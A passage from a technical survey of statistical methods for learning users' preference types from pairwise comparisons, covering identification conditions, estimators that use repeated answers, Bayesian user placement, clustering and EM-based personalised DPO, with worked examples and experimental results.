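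This works only if no term is missing. The coefficient of each power depends on a polynomial in J, the number of other options. For t² it is J − 1, and for t³ it is J² − 4J + 1. All these polynomials have whole-number coefficients, a leading coefficient of 1 and a constant term of 1 or −1. A standard result in algebra implies that the only positive whole number that can make one of them zero is J = 1, which is a choice between two responses.

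Chidambaram and colleagues also say that no finite number of two-way choices per person is sufficient. Their lemma proves this only for one choice each, and the method of Bajari and colleagues shows that two are enough under the same conditions. When one person answers two questions with utility differences t and t′, the chance of picking *a* both times contains the terms β²·t·t′/16, β⁴·t·t′³ times a constant, and so on. Averaging these terms over people gives the averages of the even powers of β, and single answers give those of the odd powers.

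Linked pairs can also require fewer people than three-way choices. In the running example, about 700 people must choose among three responses for the gap between 64.2% and 60.6% to equal twice the sampling error. With two linked answers, about 65 people are enough.

Bajari and colleagues mention that single two-way choices can also be enough if we assume that a person's weights on different features are statistically independent. But a user type is a group of people who share a combination of tastes, so this assumption would rule out the patterns the developer wants to find.

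### How realistic the three-option conditions are

A developer can vary the length of a response almost continuously, but a response either refuses a request or doesn't. In 2009, Bajari and colleagues knew of no work on identifying tastes for such on/off features. The features must also vary separately, because if the longer responses in a dataset are always the more detailed ones, no number of choices will show whether people like length or detail.

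The independence condition is likely to fail on a site where users write their own prompts, because programmers will mostly see answers about code. A company can satisfy the condition by assigning prompts and responses at random, but not if it collects choices from users of an already personalised chatbot.

The rule for choosing among three responses may also be wrong. If *b* and *c* are alike, indifferent users may treat them as a single option and pick *a* more than a third of the time. If they picked *a* 42.5% of the time instead of 33.3%, the 60/40 population would again match the 80/20 population.

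Three options are enough in Fox and colleagues' setting, although *MoPLEx* showed that rankings of three responses can't identify even two types. The *MoPLEx* result concerns a fixed set of responses to which each type may give any scores. Fox and colleagues assume that the same weights explain choices from many different sets, which supplies most of the additional information.

Even when all the conditions hold, the estimate may be poor. Bajari and colleagues warn that small errors in the vote shares may cause large errors in the estimated distribution. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves that, under the conditions of the theorem, identification of the distribution's cumulative shares and percentiles is "necessarily irregular". A developer estimating such a quantity, for example the share of users who dislike long answers, therefore can't rely on the usual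 rule that four times as much data halves the error. Assuming a small, fixed number of types can make estimation easier, but the developer then has to defend that assumption.

The theorem also does not show which weights a given person holds. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's own two-way choices can reveal those weights, but only if there are at least as many different comparisons as features and the person's choice probability is known for each comparison. A reward model with thousands of features would need thousands of comparisons from every person.

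### How many repeats average utility needs

Aiyer and Shao rank options by average utility, without user types. They treat each combination of a user and a task as a separate case, in which the user compares the same two options d times. They ask how large d must be if the developer can recruit as many users as necessary.

The number of repeats needed, d, depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that d must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that this is enough. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of repeats.

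The obvious method, which estimates each user's utility difference separately and then averages, does much worse. If a user picks *a* in w of d comparisons, the Bradley-Terry estimate of that user's utility difference is log(w/(d − w)). The developer caps estimates at the largest possible difference before averaging over users. For a user whose true difference is at that limit, the capped estimate can be too low but never too high. This causes an error of order 1/√d that recruiting more users doesn't remove, so d must grow like 1/Δ² to get the error below Δ.

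Their correction replaces each logarithm with a *harmonic number*, H_k = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/k, with H_0 = 0. The estimate for one user becomes

H_w − H_(d−w).

To see why this helps, let p be the chance that the user picks *a*. The true utility difference is log(p/(1 − p)), which equals the infinite series

(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

The average value of the harmonic estimate is exactly the sum of the first d terms of this series, so its average error is the sum of the remaining terms, which shrinks exponentially with d. For a user whose true difference is 2, which is also the limit, 40 comparisons give an average error of 0.16 with the obvious method and about 0.001 with harmonic numbers.

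#### Why fewer repeats cannot be enough

A sequence of d answers in which *a* wins w times has probability p^w·(1 − p)^(d−w), a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Two populations therefore produce the same distribution of answers if the averages of p, p², …, p^d are the same in both. But log(p/(1 − p)) is not a polynomial, so its average can differ. Aiyer and Shao construct two such populations that differ in which option has the higher average utility.

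The size of the gap they can hide is the largest error of the best polynomial approximation to log(p/(1 − p)). If no one's utility difference exceeds 2, we can work it out for small d:

| Answers per user | Average lead that the data can hide |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | about 0.13 |
| 3 or 4 | about 0.017 |
| 5 or 6 | about 0.003 |

The second answer doesn't help in the worst case. The curve log(p/(1 − p)) is antisymmetric around p = ½, so its best quadratic approximation is a straight line. Two answers were enough to reveal whether a disagreement lasts, but a guarantee about a small lead in average utility requires at least three.

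The number of repeats needed also depends on how strong preferences can be. By the same calculation, making the gap ten times smaller requires at least about 3 more repeats when differences stay below 2, and at least about 11 more when they can reach 4.6. At a difference of 4.6, a person chooses the same option 99 times in 100.

#### A scheme that asks most people only once or twice

In the series above, p^k is the chance that a user's first k answers all favour *a*. A developer can estimate that term without estimating p, by checking whether those k answers all favour *a*. Aiyer and Shao therefore draw a random number K, usually small, for each user and use only the first K answers. They divide each term by the probability that K is large enough to include it, which compensates for the users who were never asked that many times.

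Most users then answer only a few times, while a small number answer often. The maximum number of answers per user still has to grow with log(1/Δ), but the average stays constant as Δ shrinks. In a simulation with five options, Aiyer and Shao reduced the gap from 0.06 to 0.002, and the average stayed between 1 and 2.24.

They also built a simulated population from Arena votes by sorting the prompts into 30 groups and fitting separate scores in each. When they chose a mix of prompts that was hard for the obvious method, that method needed many more repeats, while the number needed by the three improved methods hardly changed.

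The required number of users is still large. It grows like 1/Δ², so halving the gap Δ requires four times as many users. Only the number of answers needed from each user is smaller.

These methods are at least as vulnerable as the estimate of τ to people remembering their earlier answers. If everyone answered once and then repeated that answer nine times, each person's harmonic estimate would be H_10, or 2.93, in favour of the option they picked first. A mild preference would count as much as a strong one, and the average would depend only on the share of first votes, as it does with pooled data.

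When the options are language models, a developer could prevent copying by having both models write fresh answers each time. But a user's preference between the models would then vary from one pair of answers to the next, and a model's win rate with that one user could mislead in the same way as pooled votes.

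## How many comparisons it takes to place one person in a type

Suppose a developer already knows which types exist, how common each one is and how its members choose. When a new user answers a few questions, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability that the user belongs to each type.

### Updating the odds

With two types, A and B, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds of A = old odds of A × (chance that type A gives this answer ÷ chance that type B gives it).

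The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If a person's answers are independent once we know their type, we can multiply the ratios from their answers.

Suppose two types, A and B, are equally common. Given a pair of responses, members of A choose the first with probability 0.8, and members of B choose it with probability 0.2. The odds that a person belongs to A start at 1 to 1. Choosing the first response multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and choosing the second divides them by 4. Three such answers in A's favour therefore give odds of 64 to 1, or a 98.5% chance of A. Two in favour and one against give 4 to 1, the same as a single answer in favour.

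Only about half of type A's members give three answers in a row that are typical of A. A developer who always guesses the more likely type is right for 80% of users after one question that separates the types, 90% after three and 94% after five.

Members of a rare type take more comparisons to place. If 80% of users belong to type A and the rest to type B, the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of A. When each answer changes the odds by a factor of 4, one answer favouring B only makes them even. To reach odds of 64 to 1 for the correct type, a member of A needs two more answers favouring A than B, while a member of B needs four more favouring B than A.

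More types also require more answers. An answer this noisy carries at most 0.28 bits of information, and naming one of ten equally common types takes 3.3 bits. Placing someone with near certainty would therefore take about 12 answers, even with ideal questions. The Chatbot Arena log has fewer than four votes per identifier.

### Most questions do not separate the types

When both types choose alike on a pair, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer doesn't change the odds. If one pair in five separates the types, five random comparisons will include no separating pair with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so about a third of users would answer five questions without revealing anything about their type.

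| Questions each user answers | Users placed correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 separating pair | 80% |
| 5 random pairs | 71% |
| 5 separating pairs | 94% |
| 32 random pairs | 94% |

One well-chosen question is better than five random ones. The developer can also ask fewer questions by deciding when to stop for each user. Asking questions that separate the two types until the odds reach 64 to 1 for either type takes 4.8 questions on average and places 98.5% of users correctly. If the developer fixes the number in advance, matching that accuracy takes 11 questions per user, because some users give mixed answers and everyone else has to answer as many questions as those users need.

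### Grouping users to learn the types

In practice, the developer has to learn the types from the same sparse answers. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) analyses the obvious procedure of sorting users into groups and then fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each group.

Sorting users into types is the harder step. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, so two users of the same type who each compare ten random pairs will usually have no pair in common. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each user by a *net-win vector*, which lists, for each item, how many times the user chose it minus how many times they rejected it. If one user picks item 1 over item 2 and another picks item 1 over item 3, both choices add 1 to the first entry of the user's vector. For m items, the vectors keep the types about as far apart as the full lists of answers do, and reduce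 the noise by a factor of about √m. The algorithm then finds the main directions in which the vectors differ and groups users who are close together along those directions.

For n users of r types, Wu and colleagues prove that about

r · max(m, n) · log m · (log n)²

comparisons per type are enough to place all but a share 1/log n of each type's members. With 100,000 users, that share is 9%. When users outnumber items, the bound works out at about r²·log m·(log n)² comparisons from each user. Doubling the number of types therefore quadruples the requirement, and recruiting more users doesn't reduce it.

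The theorem is best read as describing how the number of comparisons needed grows, because its constants are far too large for planning. With two types, 50 items and 100,000 users, its condition would require about 530,000 comparisons from each user, but 50 items form only 1,225 pairs.

Fitting the scores takes much less data. If the developer knew everyone's type, about m·log m comparisons per type would be enough for m items, up to a constant factor. For 50 items that is roughly 200 comparisons, which a type with thousands of members could supply without anyone answering more than once. Misplacing some users does little harm at this step, because the error it adds to a type's scores is at most proportional to the share of users misplaced.

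The proof assumes that the types are equally large, that the developer knows how many there are, that users compare randomly chosen pairs, and that each type's scores are drawn independently at random. The last assumption makes the types easier to tell apart, because two types with unrelated scores disagree on about half of all pairs. Real types would probably agree more often.

### Treating users as documents

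A developer can also learn the types without placing anyone in one. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *A Topic Modeling Approach to Ranking*, borrow a method that finds the topics in a collection of documents from which words occur together. Here users correspond to documents, choices ("item 1 over item 2") to words, and rankings of all the items to topics. Each user has their own mix of a few shared rankings, and for each comparison draws a ranking from that mix and follows it. Strict types are the special case in which each user's mix contains only one ranking.

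The method counts how often the same person makes two particular choices, so it needs at least two comparisons from each user. Ding and colleagues prove that it recovers the shared rankings as the number of users grows, even if each user makes only two comparisons.

Their main condition is *separability*, which means that each ranking must place some item above another where all the other rankings have the reverse order. Anyone who makes that choice must have been following that ranking at the time. Those people's choices on other pairs therefore show how the ranking's followers choose, whereas any other choice is made by followers of several rankings. The algorithm finds the choices unique to one ranking and uses them to reconstruct the rankings.

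Separability is plausible when there are many items and few rankings. With ten random rankings, the chance that a given ranking orders a given pair differently from all nine others is 1/512. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, so each ranking would have about ten such pairs. Ten items form only 45 pairs, so most rankings would have none.

Exact separability fails if people sometimes make mistakes, because followers of any ranking will then occasionally make any choice. *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from pairwise comparisons* (Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama, 2015) proves a similar result for noisy rankings, provided that the choices that identify each ranking are rare enough among followers of the others. In the paper's simulation with ten rankings of 100 films, the error went to zero as the number of users grew if followers of a ranking reversed neighbouring films up to 17% of the time.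 At 33%, some error remained however many users there were.

That simulation gave each user 300 comparisons. The theorem allows two, but for 50 items and two comparisons each, the formula in *A Topic Modeling Approach to Ranking* guarantees recovery only with more than 10²⁰ users. The number of users actually needed is probably much smaller, but nobody has shown that it is practical.

Even if the developer knew the types perfectly, they could not reliably place these users. The two types in our example fit the model if members of A follow one ranking 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, while members of B do the reverse. Given two random comparisons from each of an unlimited number of users, the developer would learn both rankings exactly. But 64% of users would not see a separating pair, and the best possible guess would place only 61% of users correctly.

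### What more users cannot improve

A model can also share information between people without sorting them into types. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, assume that the table of rewards, with a row for each user and a column for each item, has *low rank*. This means that each user's rewards are again weighted sums of the items' features, but there are only a small number r of features, and the developer has to learn them from the choices. A population of r types is the special case in which each user has a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest.

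With 100,000 users, 50 items and three features, the table has five million cells, but about 300,000 numbers describe it completely. Negahban and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed is larger than 300,000 by only a logarithmic factor, and that no method can do much better.

All but 150 of those numbers are the users' own weights. If each user makes c comparisons, the lower bound on the typical error is proportional to √(r/c) once there is a reasonable amount of data. Adding more users who each make c comparisons therefore doesn't change the bound, and halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons per user.

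*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives an error bound with the same split for language-model reward models. One part of the error shrinks as the total number of comparisons from everyone grows. Another part, from fitting each person's own parameters, shrinks only as that person makes more comparisons.

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, assume that each user has an ideal item somewhere in a space of d dimensions and prefers whichever option is closer to it. All users share one measure of distance, which the developer wants to learn. Wang and colleagues prove that, for almost any set of items, d or fewer comparisons per user reveal nothing about this measure, even with infinitely many users and even if users report exactly how much closer one option is. Each new user adds at most d equations but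 also d unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal item, so the developer can make any measure of distance fit the answers by moving the ideal items.

Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a few rankings account for everyone's choices, while Wang and colleagues let every user's ideal be different. Wang and colleagues also find an exception when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few dimensions. A few comparisons per user within each group can then reveal the shared measure one piece at a time.

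### Choosing the next question

Statisticians have a general theory of choosing questions. In *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) study a decision maker who knows that exactly one of several hypotheses is true and picks the most informative test at each step. To place a person in a type, we can treat the types as the hypotheses and pairs of responses as the tests. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) separates the benefit of stopping at the right time from the benefit of choosing each test based on earlier results.

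With our two types, all separating pairs are equally informative, so the developer only has to decide when to stop asking. With four types, the choice of question can matter too. Suppose one question separates types A and B from types C and D, another separates only A from B, and a third separates only C from D. If people answer consistently, a developer who picks each question after seeing the previous answer needs two questions, while one who fixes the list in advance needs all three.

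The savings can be much larger when the aim is to learn a person's full ranking. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, use the same ideal-item model but assume the developer already knows every item's position. Their algorithm skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers. For n items in d dimensions, it needs on the order of d·log n comparisons on average.

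Fifty items in two dimensions allow about 731,000 rankings, so identifying one takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers. If the developer picks half of the 1,225 pairs at random, the answers determine the ranking at most a quarter of the time. Random questions do less badly if a rough idea of the person's taste is enough, because most of them are needed only to settle the last few close pairs.

A live service may also show the user poor options while it is learning. Researchers measure this by *regret*, the total amount by which the options shown fall short of the user's best option. In *Latent Preference Bandits*, Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025) assume that the developer knows how each type ranks the options, but not how strongly any individual feels. At each step, their algorithm draws a type from an approximate posterior, shows that type's favourite option and updates the posterior.

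In a simulation with five types and ten options, the algorithm did about as well as one that knew each type's exact average ratings, and it did better when members of the same type used the rating scale differently. However, each simulated person gave 200 numerical ratings, which carried more information than the same number of pairwise choices would have.

Mwai and colleagues prove a regret bound only for a cruder method, which tries just the options that are some type's favourite, though they expect a similar bound for their main algorithm. With k options and m types, the cruder method's regret after T steps grows at most like √(min(k, m)·T). If there are 50 options, knowing that users fall into five types therefore reduces the bound by about two thirds.

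*Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (2025) bounds the regret of a system that learns from pairwise choices and has to discover the groups as it goes. Part of the regret comes from the time it takes to group users correctly. After that, the regret depends on the number of groups, not the number of users. Grouping helps only if users stay long enough for the system to group them.

### Learning across short sessions

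*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests the harder case in which each person asks 24 questions and never returns. For each question, a tutoring system called CODuel picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a worked example, and the student chooses between the two answers. CODuel starts with no data. After each session, it refits a mixture of preference patterns to all completed sessions and uses the mixture as its prior for the next student.

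The researchers simulated the students by giving a language model written profiles to act out. Showing random pairs of answers causes some avoidable regret, and the scores below give the percentage of it that each method removed. A method would score 100% if it always showed each student's two best answers.

| Method | Eight new profiles | 350 mixed profiles | 350 profiles with quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
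| Learn each student separately | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best linear rule for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Earlier students' choices therefore added 17 or 18 points, but more than a third of the possible improvement was not achieved. The benefit grew with more sessions. Compared with learning each student separately, CODuel reduced regret per student by 14% to 16% in the first quarter of the run and by 27% to 31% in the last.

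The results give little evidence that the system needs distinct types. On the students that Puech and colleagues used for development, a single bell-shaped distribution of preferences did as well as the mixture, as long as the system learned how widely preferences varied. Using a single narrow type without that learned spread raised regret by 16%. In a separate numerical simulation, CODuel gained most when the population consisted of a few types.

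Planning ahead made little difference either. CODuel sometimes shows a worse pair because the answer would be informative, but this lowered regret by only 0.5%, which could easily be chance. With six styles, the pairs that look best for the student may already reveal enough.

A prior learned from other people can also do harm. Relying on earlier users raised regret by 13% when simulated users had nothing in common. CODuel avoids most of this increase by checking whether its prior has predicted past users' choices better than learning each user alone would have. Puech and colleagues do not prove a bound on regret or a guarantee against harmful transfer. In the only human check, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students. The language model agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and the other 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70%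 of the time.

A developer with no earlier users could ask a language model what a newcomer is likely to prefer. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a prior built this way predicted people's choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior, before the system had seen any of those choices. A model fitted to population data could still do better, mainly because it estimated average preferences more accurately.

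### Why free-form text is harder

Nearly all of these guarantees assume a fixed list of items that many people compare, or known features for every item. On a chat site, users write their own prompts and the chatbot writes new responses each time. Usually nobody has judged the same pair of responses before, so the developer has no record of how each type chooses between them and can't calculate the likelihood ratio directly.

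If every comparison involves two new responses, collecting more data doesn't make it possible to estimate the scores. There are only m/2 comparisons for m responses, and estimating even one type's scores takes at least about m. The topic-model proofs don't apply either, because they need each pair to be compared by many different users.

One way to get a fixed list of items is to use the language models as the items, as Chatbot Arena's rankings do. But which model a user prefers depends on the prompt. If one model is better at code and another at letters, programmers and letter-writers will look like two types even if they would prefer the same answer to every prompt.

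Another way is to train a model that predicts how each type would choose between any two texts. The posterior is then only as accurate as those predictions. Suppose the developer believes type A chooses a certain response with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.2, but the true figures are 0.65 and 0.35. After three such answers in A's favour, the calculated odds are 64 to 1, while the correct odds are about 6 to 1. The errors may also all favour the same type. If the model wrongly predicts that type A likes bullet points, every choice of a bulleted answer counts as evidence for A, and further answers make the developer more confident without making the placement more accurate.

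Puech and colleagues keep the list of options fixed by choosing among six styles instead of individual answers. The text changes with every question, but the system can apply what it has learned about a style to the next one. However, it can learn only about differences between those six styles. If a student wants shorter sentences and none of the styles offers them, the student may look like someone with weak preferences.

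## Simulated populations: mixture models fitted by expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates users' types and the reward model for each type when neither is known in advance. It alternates between using the current reward models to estimate each user's type with Bayes' rule and using those estimates to refit the reward models.

Researchers usually test EM first on simulated users with planted types, so that they can compare what the method finds with the truth. The simulated users fall into exactly the kind of groups the method is designed to find, and they never get tired or change their minds. Because these conditions suit the method, a failure is more informative than a success. The test can't show whether real users fall into groups at all.

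### How EM-DPO works

Chidambaram and colleagues apply EM directly to language models, in a method they call EM-DPO. It assumes that each person belongs to one of K types and that people of every type see the same mix of prompts. It produces K language models, one for each type:

1. Start with K copies of one language model, a rough first sorting of the users, and equal shares η_k = 1/K for the types.
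2. For each person i, multiply together the probabilities that copy k gives to that person's choices, and call the product L_ik. The probability that the person belongs to type k is then γ_ik = η_k·L_ik / Σ_m η_m·L_im.
3. Set each share η_k to the average of γ_ik over all people. Retrain copy k with DPO on everybody's choices, giving each choice by person i the weight γ_ik.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds.

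The probabilities in step 2 come from the same formula as in ordinary DPO. For example, suppose two types are equally common and a person makes three choices. If one copy gives those choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, their product is 0.336. If the other copy gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the product is 0.06. The person then belongs to the first copy's type with probability 0.336/0.396, or about 85%, so each choice has a weight of 0.85 in retraining the first copy and 0.15 in retraining the second.

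The method needs the rough sorting in step 1. Without it, the copies would start out identical and give everyone a probability of 1/K for every type, so they would all train on the same weighted data and remain identical. Chidambaram and colleagues get the first sorting from K-means, a standard clustering method.

### One answer per person

EM-DPO will run on data with one binary choice per person, but it can't learn the types from such data. Suppose half the users prefer *a* to *b* with strength 2 and the other half prefer *b* to *a* with strength 2, so the votes split evenly. EM starts from a guess of two equally common types with opposite preferences of strength 1, the first preferring *a*. Someone who picks *a* then belongs to the first type with probability σ(1), or 73%, and someone who picks *b* belongs to it with probability 27%. In the weighted data for the first type, *a* wins 73%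 of the time, which corresponds to a preference of strength 1. EM has returned its starting guess, and it would do the same if it started from 0.1 or 5.

With two linked answers per person, the estimate moves. The table shows the estimated strength of preference when each camp feels equally strongly about both questions:

| Round | One answer each | Two answers each, opposed camps of strength 2 | Two answers each, everyone indifferent |
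|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.91 | 0.62 |

The estimates in the last two columns are heading for the correct values of 2 and 0, though the last one gets there slowly.

Some methods lose this advantage even when the data are linked. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of K Bradley-Terry models in which each annotation has its own hidden type and the type shares depend on the prompt. Because one person's annotations need not share a type, the fit depends only on the pooled win rates.

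### Hard assignment

An earlier method puts each user entirely in the most likely type. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, assign each user to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that user's choices, then refit each reward model to the users assigned to it. They tested this on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, half with one set of preferences and half with another. By the fourth round, the method had sorted all 60 correctly. The test was easy because the groups were the same size and the researchers gave the method the number of groups.

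Hard assignment can find types that don't exist. Suppose everyone chooses at random between *a* and *b*, and the method starts with two opposed types. If each person answers one question, everyone who picked *a* goes into one type and everyone who picked *b* into the other, so the members of each type appear to agree completely. If each person answers three such questions, users in one type choose *a* 75% of the time and users in the other choose it 25% of the time. The gap shrinks with more data, but even with 32 answers each the figures are about 57% and 43%.

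Soft weights avoid this problem, but they can blur the types together when the answers give little evidence of each user's type. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise for robots that learn from "good" and "bad" labels. Each user counts fully towards the most likely type and has a small fixed weight ν in all the others. A type that temporarily has few users is then still fitted partly to everyone else's labels. Kim and colleagues prove that, with fixed type shares, every round improves a single objective. On simulated users of walking and running robots, their method grouped users more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

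### Three personalities, two of them opposites

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on a population that two-way choices cannot reveal. Each option was a short phrase, such as "act wild and crazy", that counts for or against one of five personality traits. They planted three types:

- 30% of users like openness (weight 3) and extraversion (2) and dislike neuroticism (−2.5).
- 30% have exactly the opposite weights.
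- 40% like conscientiousness and agreeableness (2 each).

Each user answered once, choosing between two phrases in one version of the experiment and among three in the other. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, and measured how often it ranked phrases in the order a user of each type had chosen. For methods that train several models, the table gives the result for the model that best suits each type.

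| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (its opposite) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on the true types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| K-means, then DPO, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| K-means, then DPO, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

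The cancellation described earlier explains the results for two options. The opposed types are equally large, so the two-way votes are the same as if 60% of users were indifferent and 40% had personality 3. Plain DPO therefore learns much about personality 3 and almost nothing about the others. If the phrases cover the five traits evenly, even a perfect model would score only about 72% on personality 3 and 81% on the other two, because the simulated choices are noisy.

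A third option helped with the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but EM-DPO made up only about a third of the difference between guessing and training on the true types. On personality 3, it did slightly worse than plain DPO.

The improvement from 55.0% to 58.4% on personality 2 could easily be due to chance. Chidambaram and colleagues list 256 evaluation examples in their settings, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about three percentage points.

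Scoring each type by its best model also inflates the scores of any method that trains several models. When two types are exact opposites, a model that does slightly worse than chance on one does slightly better than chance on the other. Two models that lean in different directions, even arbitrarily, can therefore give best-model scores above 50% for both types. This may be why K-means with two options, which can't identify the opposed types either, beat plain DPO on both.

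### Four countries

Their other experiment gave the method much more data per person. They simulated 1,500 training users from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%), using the answers people in each country gave in opinion polls. Each simulated user answered 32 questions. For instance, a Mexican user asked about using the army against drug traffickers supported it with probability 84%, opposed it with probability 13%, and otherwise declined to answer. The researchers then picked one of the other answers at random as the rejected response.

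| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on the true countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 73.5% |
| K-means, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Plain DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 73.0% |

EM-DPO roughly matches training on the true countries, but plain DPO is only half a point behind EM-DPO and beats it for Indonesia and Mexico. Knowing everyone's country added only one point, so this dataset left little room for any method to improve. Many of the rejected answers were probably unpopular in all four countries, and a model can learn to avoid those without knowing the user's country.

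Chidambaram and colleagues put more weight on the *reward margin*, the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. EM-DPO's margins were larger than plain DPO's in every country, and on average 24% larger than those of models trained on the true countries. The researchers suggest that EM-DPO may have found further structure within countries, but they had simulated each country's users as interchangeable, so there were no subgroups to find. A model's margins also grow when it becomes more confident, for instance through longer training, even if it ranks no more pairs correctly.

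The test questions were reworded versions of questions from the training data. The experiment therefore shows that the models learned each group's answers to particular questions, but not that they could predict a group's answers to questions that were not in the training data.

### Starting points and local optima

If the retraining step finds its best fit, a round of EM never makes the observed choices less probable, but EM may still miss the best types overall. *Users as Annotators* (2025) cites the statistician Jeff Wu's 1983 proof that, under mild conditions, EM converges to a *stationary point*, where small changes to the model bring no first-order improvement. The K identical copies are at such a point if each is the best single model for all users, and a model that divides users into the wrong groups can be at one too.

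Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM-DPO is sensitive to its starting point. They suggest that users' demographics or a language model's judgments might sort users better at the start than K-means does. A developer can also run EM from several starting points and keep the result that gives users' choices the highest probability. This can help with local optima, but each run takes a lot of compute with large language models, and more runs can't make up for having only one answer per person. Shirali and colleagues object that EM-DPO is complex and has no guarantees, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

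### Choosing the number of types

EM doesn't determine K, so the developer has to choose it. Chidambaram and colleagues trained models with different values of K and compared them on validation data from each planted group. Accuracy showed no trend with K, but reward margins peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it, so the researchers chose four types for both datasets. This matched the four countries planted in one dataset, but the other had only three planted personalities.

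The measure tends to favour a larger K because it scores the best of K models for each group, and the best of four is usually better than the best of two. The K-means baseline divided users into only two groups, so part of EM-DPO's advantage over it may come from having more models to choose from. A fairer test would assign each user to a model using some of that user's choices and score that model on the rest.

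Kim and colleagues treat the choice of K, the number of types, as a practical decision. A company that sells powered exoskeletons may have to validate every control policy it ships, so it sets K by how many policies it can afford to test. This makes sense if the types are only a convenient way to share a few models among many users, but choosing K this way gives no reason to believe that the population contains K kinds of people.

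### EM on a population without types

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, tested EM on a population that doesn't divide into a few types. They created 200 "digital twins" by giving GPT-4o-mini summaries of real people's answers to about 500 survey questions, one person per twin. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the model gave the probability that a twin would prefer one response to the other. They fitted a list of 2,880 weights to each twin's probabilities and treated the average of the 200 lists as the truth. They then drew users at random from the 200 twins and simulated five choices from each user.

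The simulations used the hard-assignment method from *MaxMin-RLHF*, starting from random variations on the pooled estimate, and averaged the types it found, weighted by their numbers of users. With K = 2 types, this average was closer to the truth than an ordinary pooled reward model. The results got worse again with K = 3 and K = 5.

Aouad and colleagues offer two possible reasons: each group has less data when there are more groups, and EM may have stopped at a poor stationary point. Hard assignment may also contribute, because with only five answers per person it can exaggerate the differences between groups. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that a mixture can improve an estimate of the average even when there are no true types to recover, and that adding types doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to a varied population.

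### Estimating the average without finding types

The same researchers propose a simpler way to estimate the average that needs no identifiers. Their *sign estimator* assumes that people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. If the average person prefers *a* to *b* by D, then as many people prefer *a* by D + 3 as by D − 3.

Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the option with higher average utility. If ε is a person's deviation from the average, the share of votes for *a* is the average of σ(D + ε). When D is zero, people with deviations ε and −ε cancel out by symmetry, so the votes split evenly. The share rises with D, so *a* wins more than half the votes exactly when D is positive.

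An ordinary reward model doesn't make full use of this fact, because it is fitted to match the size of every win rate. The sign estimator instead picks the scores that put the chosen response ahead, by any margin, in as many comparisons as possible. This count jumps whenever two scores cross, which makes it hard to optimise. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace each jump with a smooth curve, 2σ(λt) − 1, where t is the score difference, and make it steeper during training by raising λ from 1 to 15.

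The ordinary method, fitting one pooled reward model to all users, can misestimate their average preferences even when those preferences are symmetric. Suppose half the users give length a weight of 2 and formality a weight of −1, while the other half give length 0 and formality 1. The average weights are 1 for length and 0 for formality. Aouad and colleagues prove that, when the differences between responses are normally distributed, a pooled reward model gives less influence to people whose choices are more consistent. Here the first group chooses more consistently, so the second group has more influence, and the pooled model gives formality about 23% as much weight as length. With unlimited data, the sign estimator gives formality no weight.

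In the test with digital twins, the sign estimator did better than both the pooled model and EM. With 200,000 comparisons, it reduced the angle between the estimated and true weights from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 12% to 8%. The population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some violation of it.

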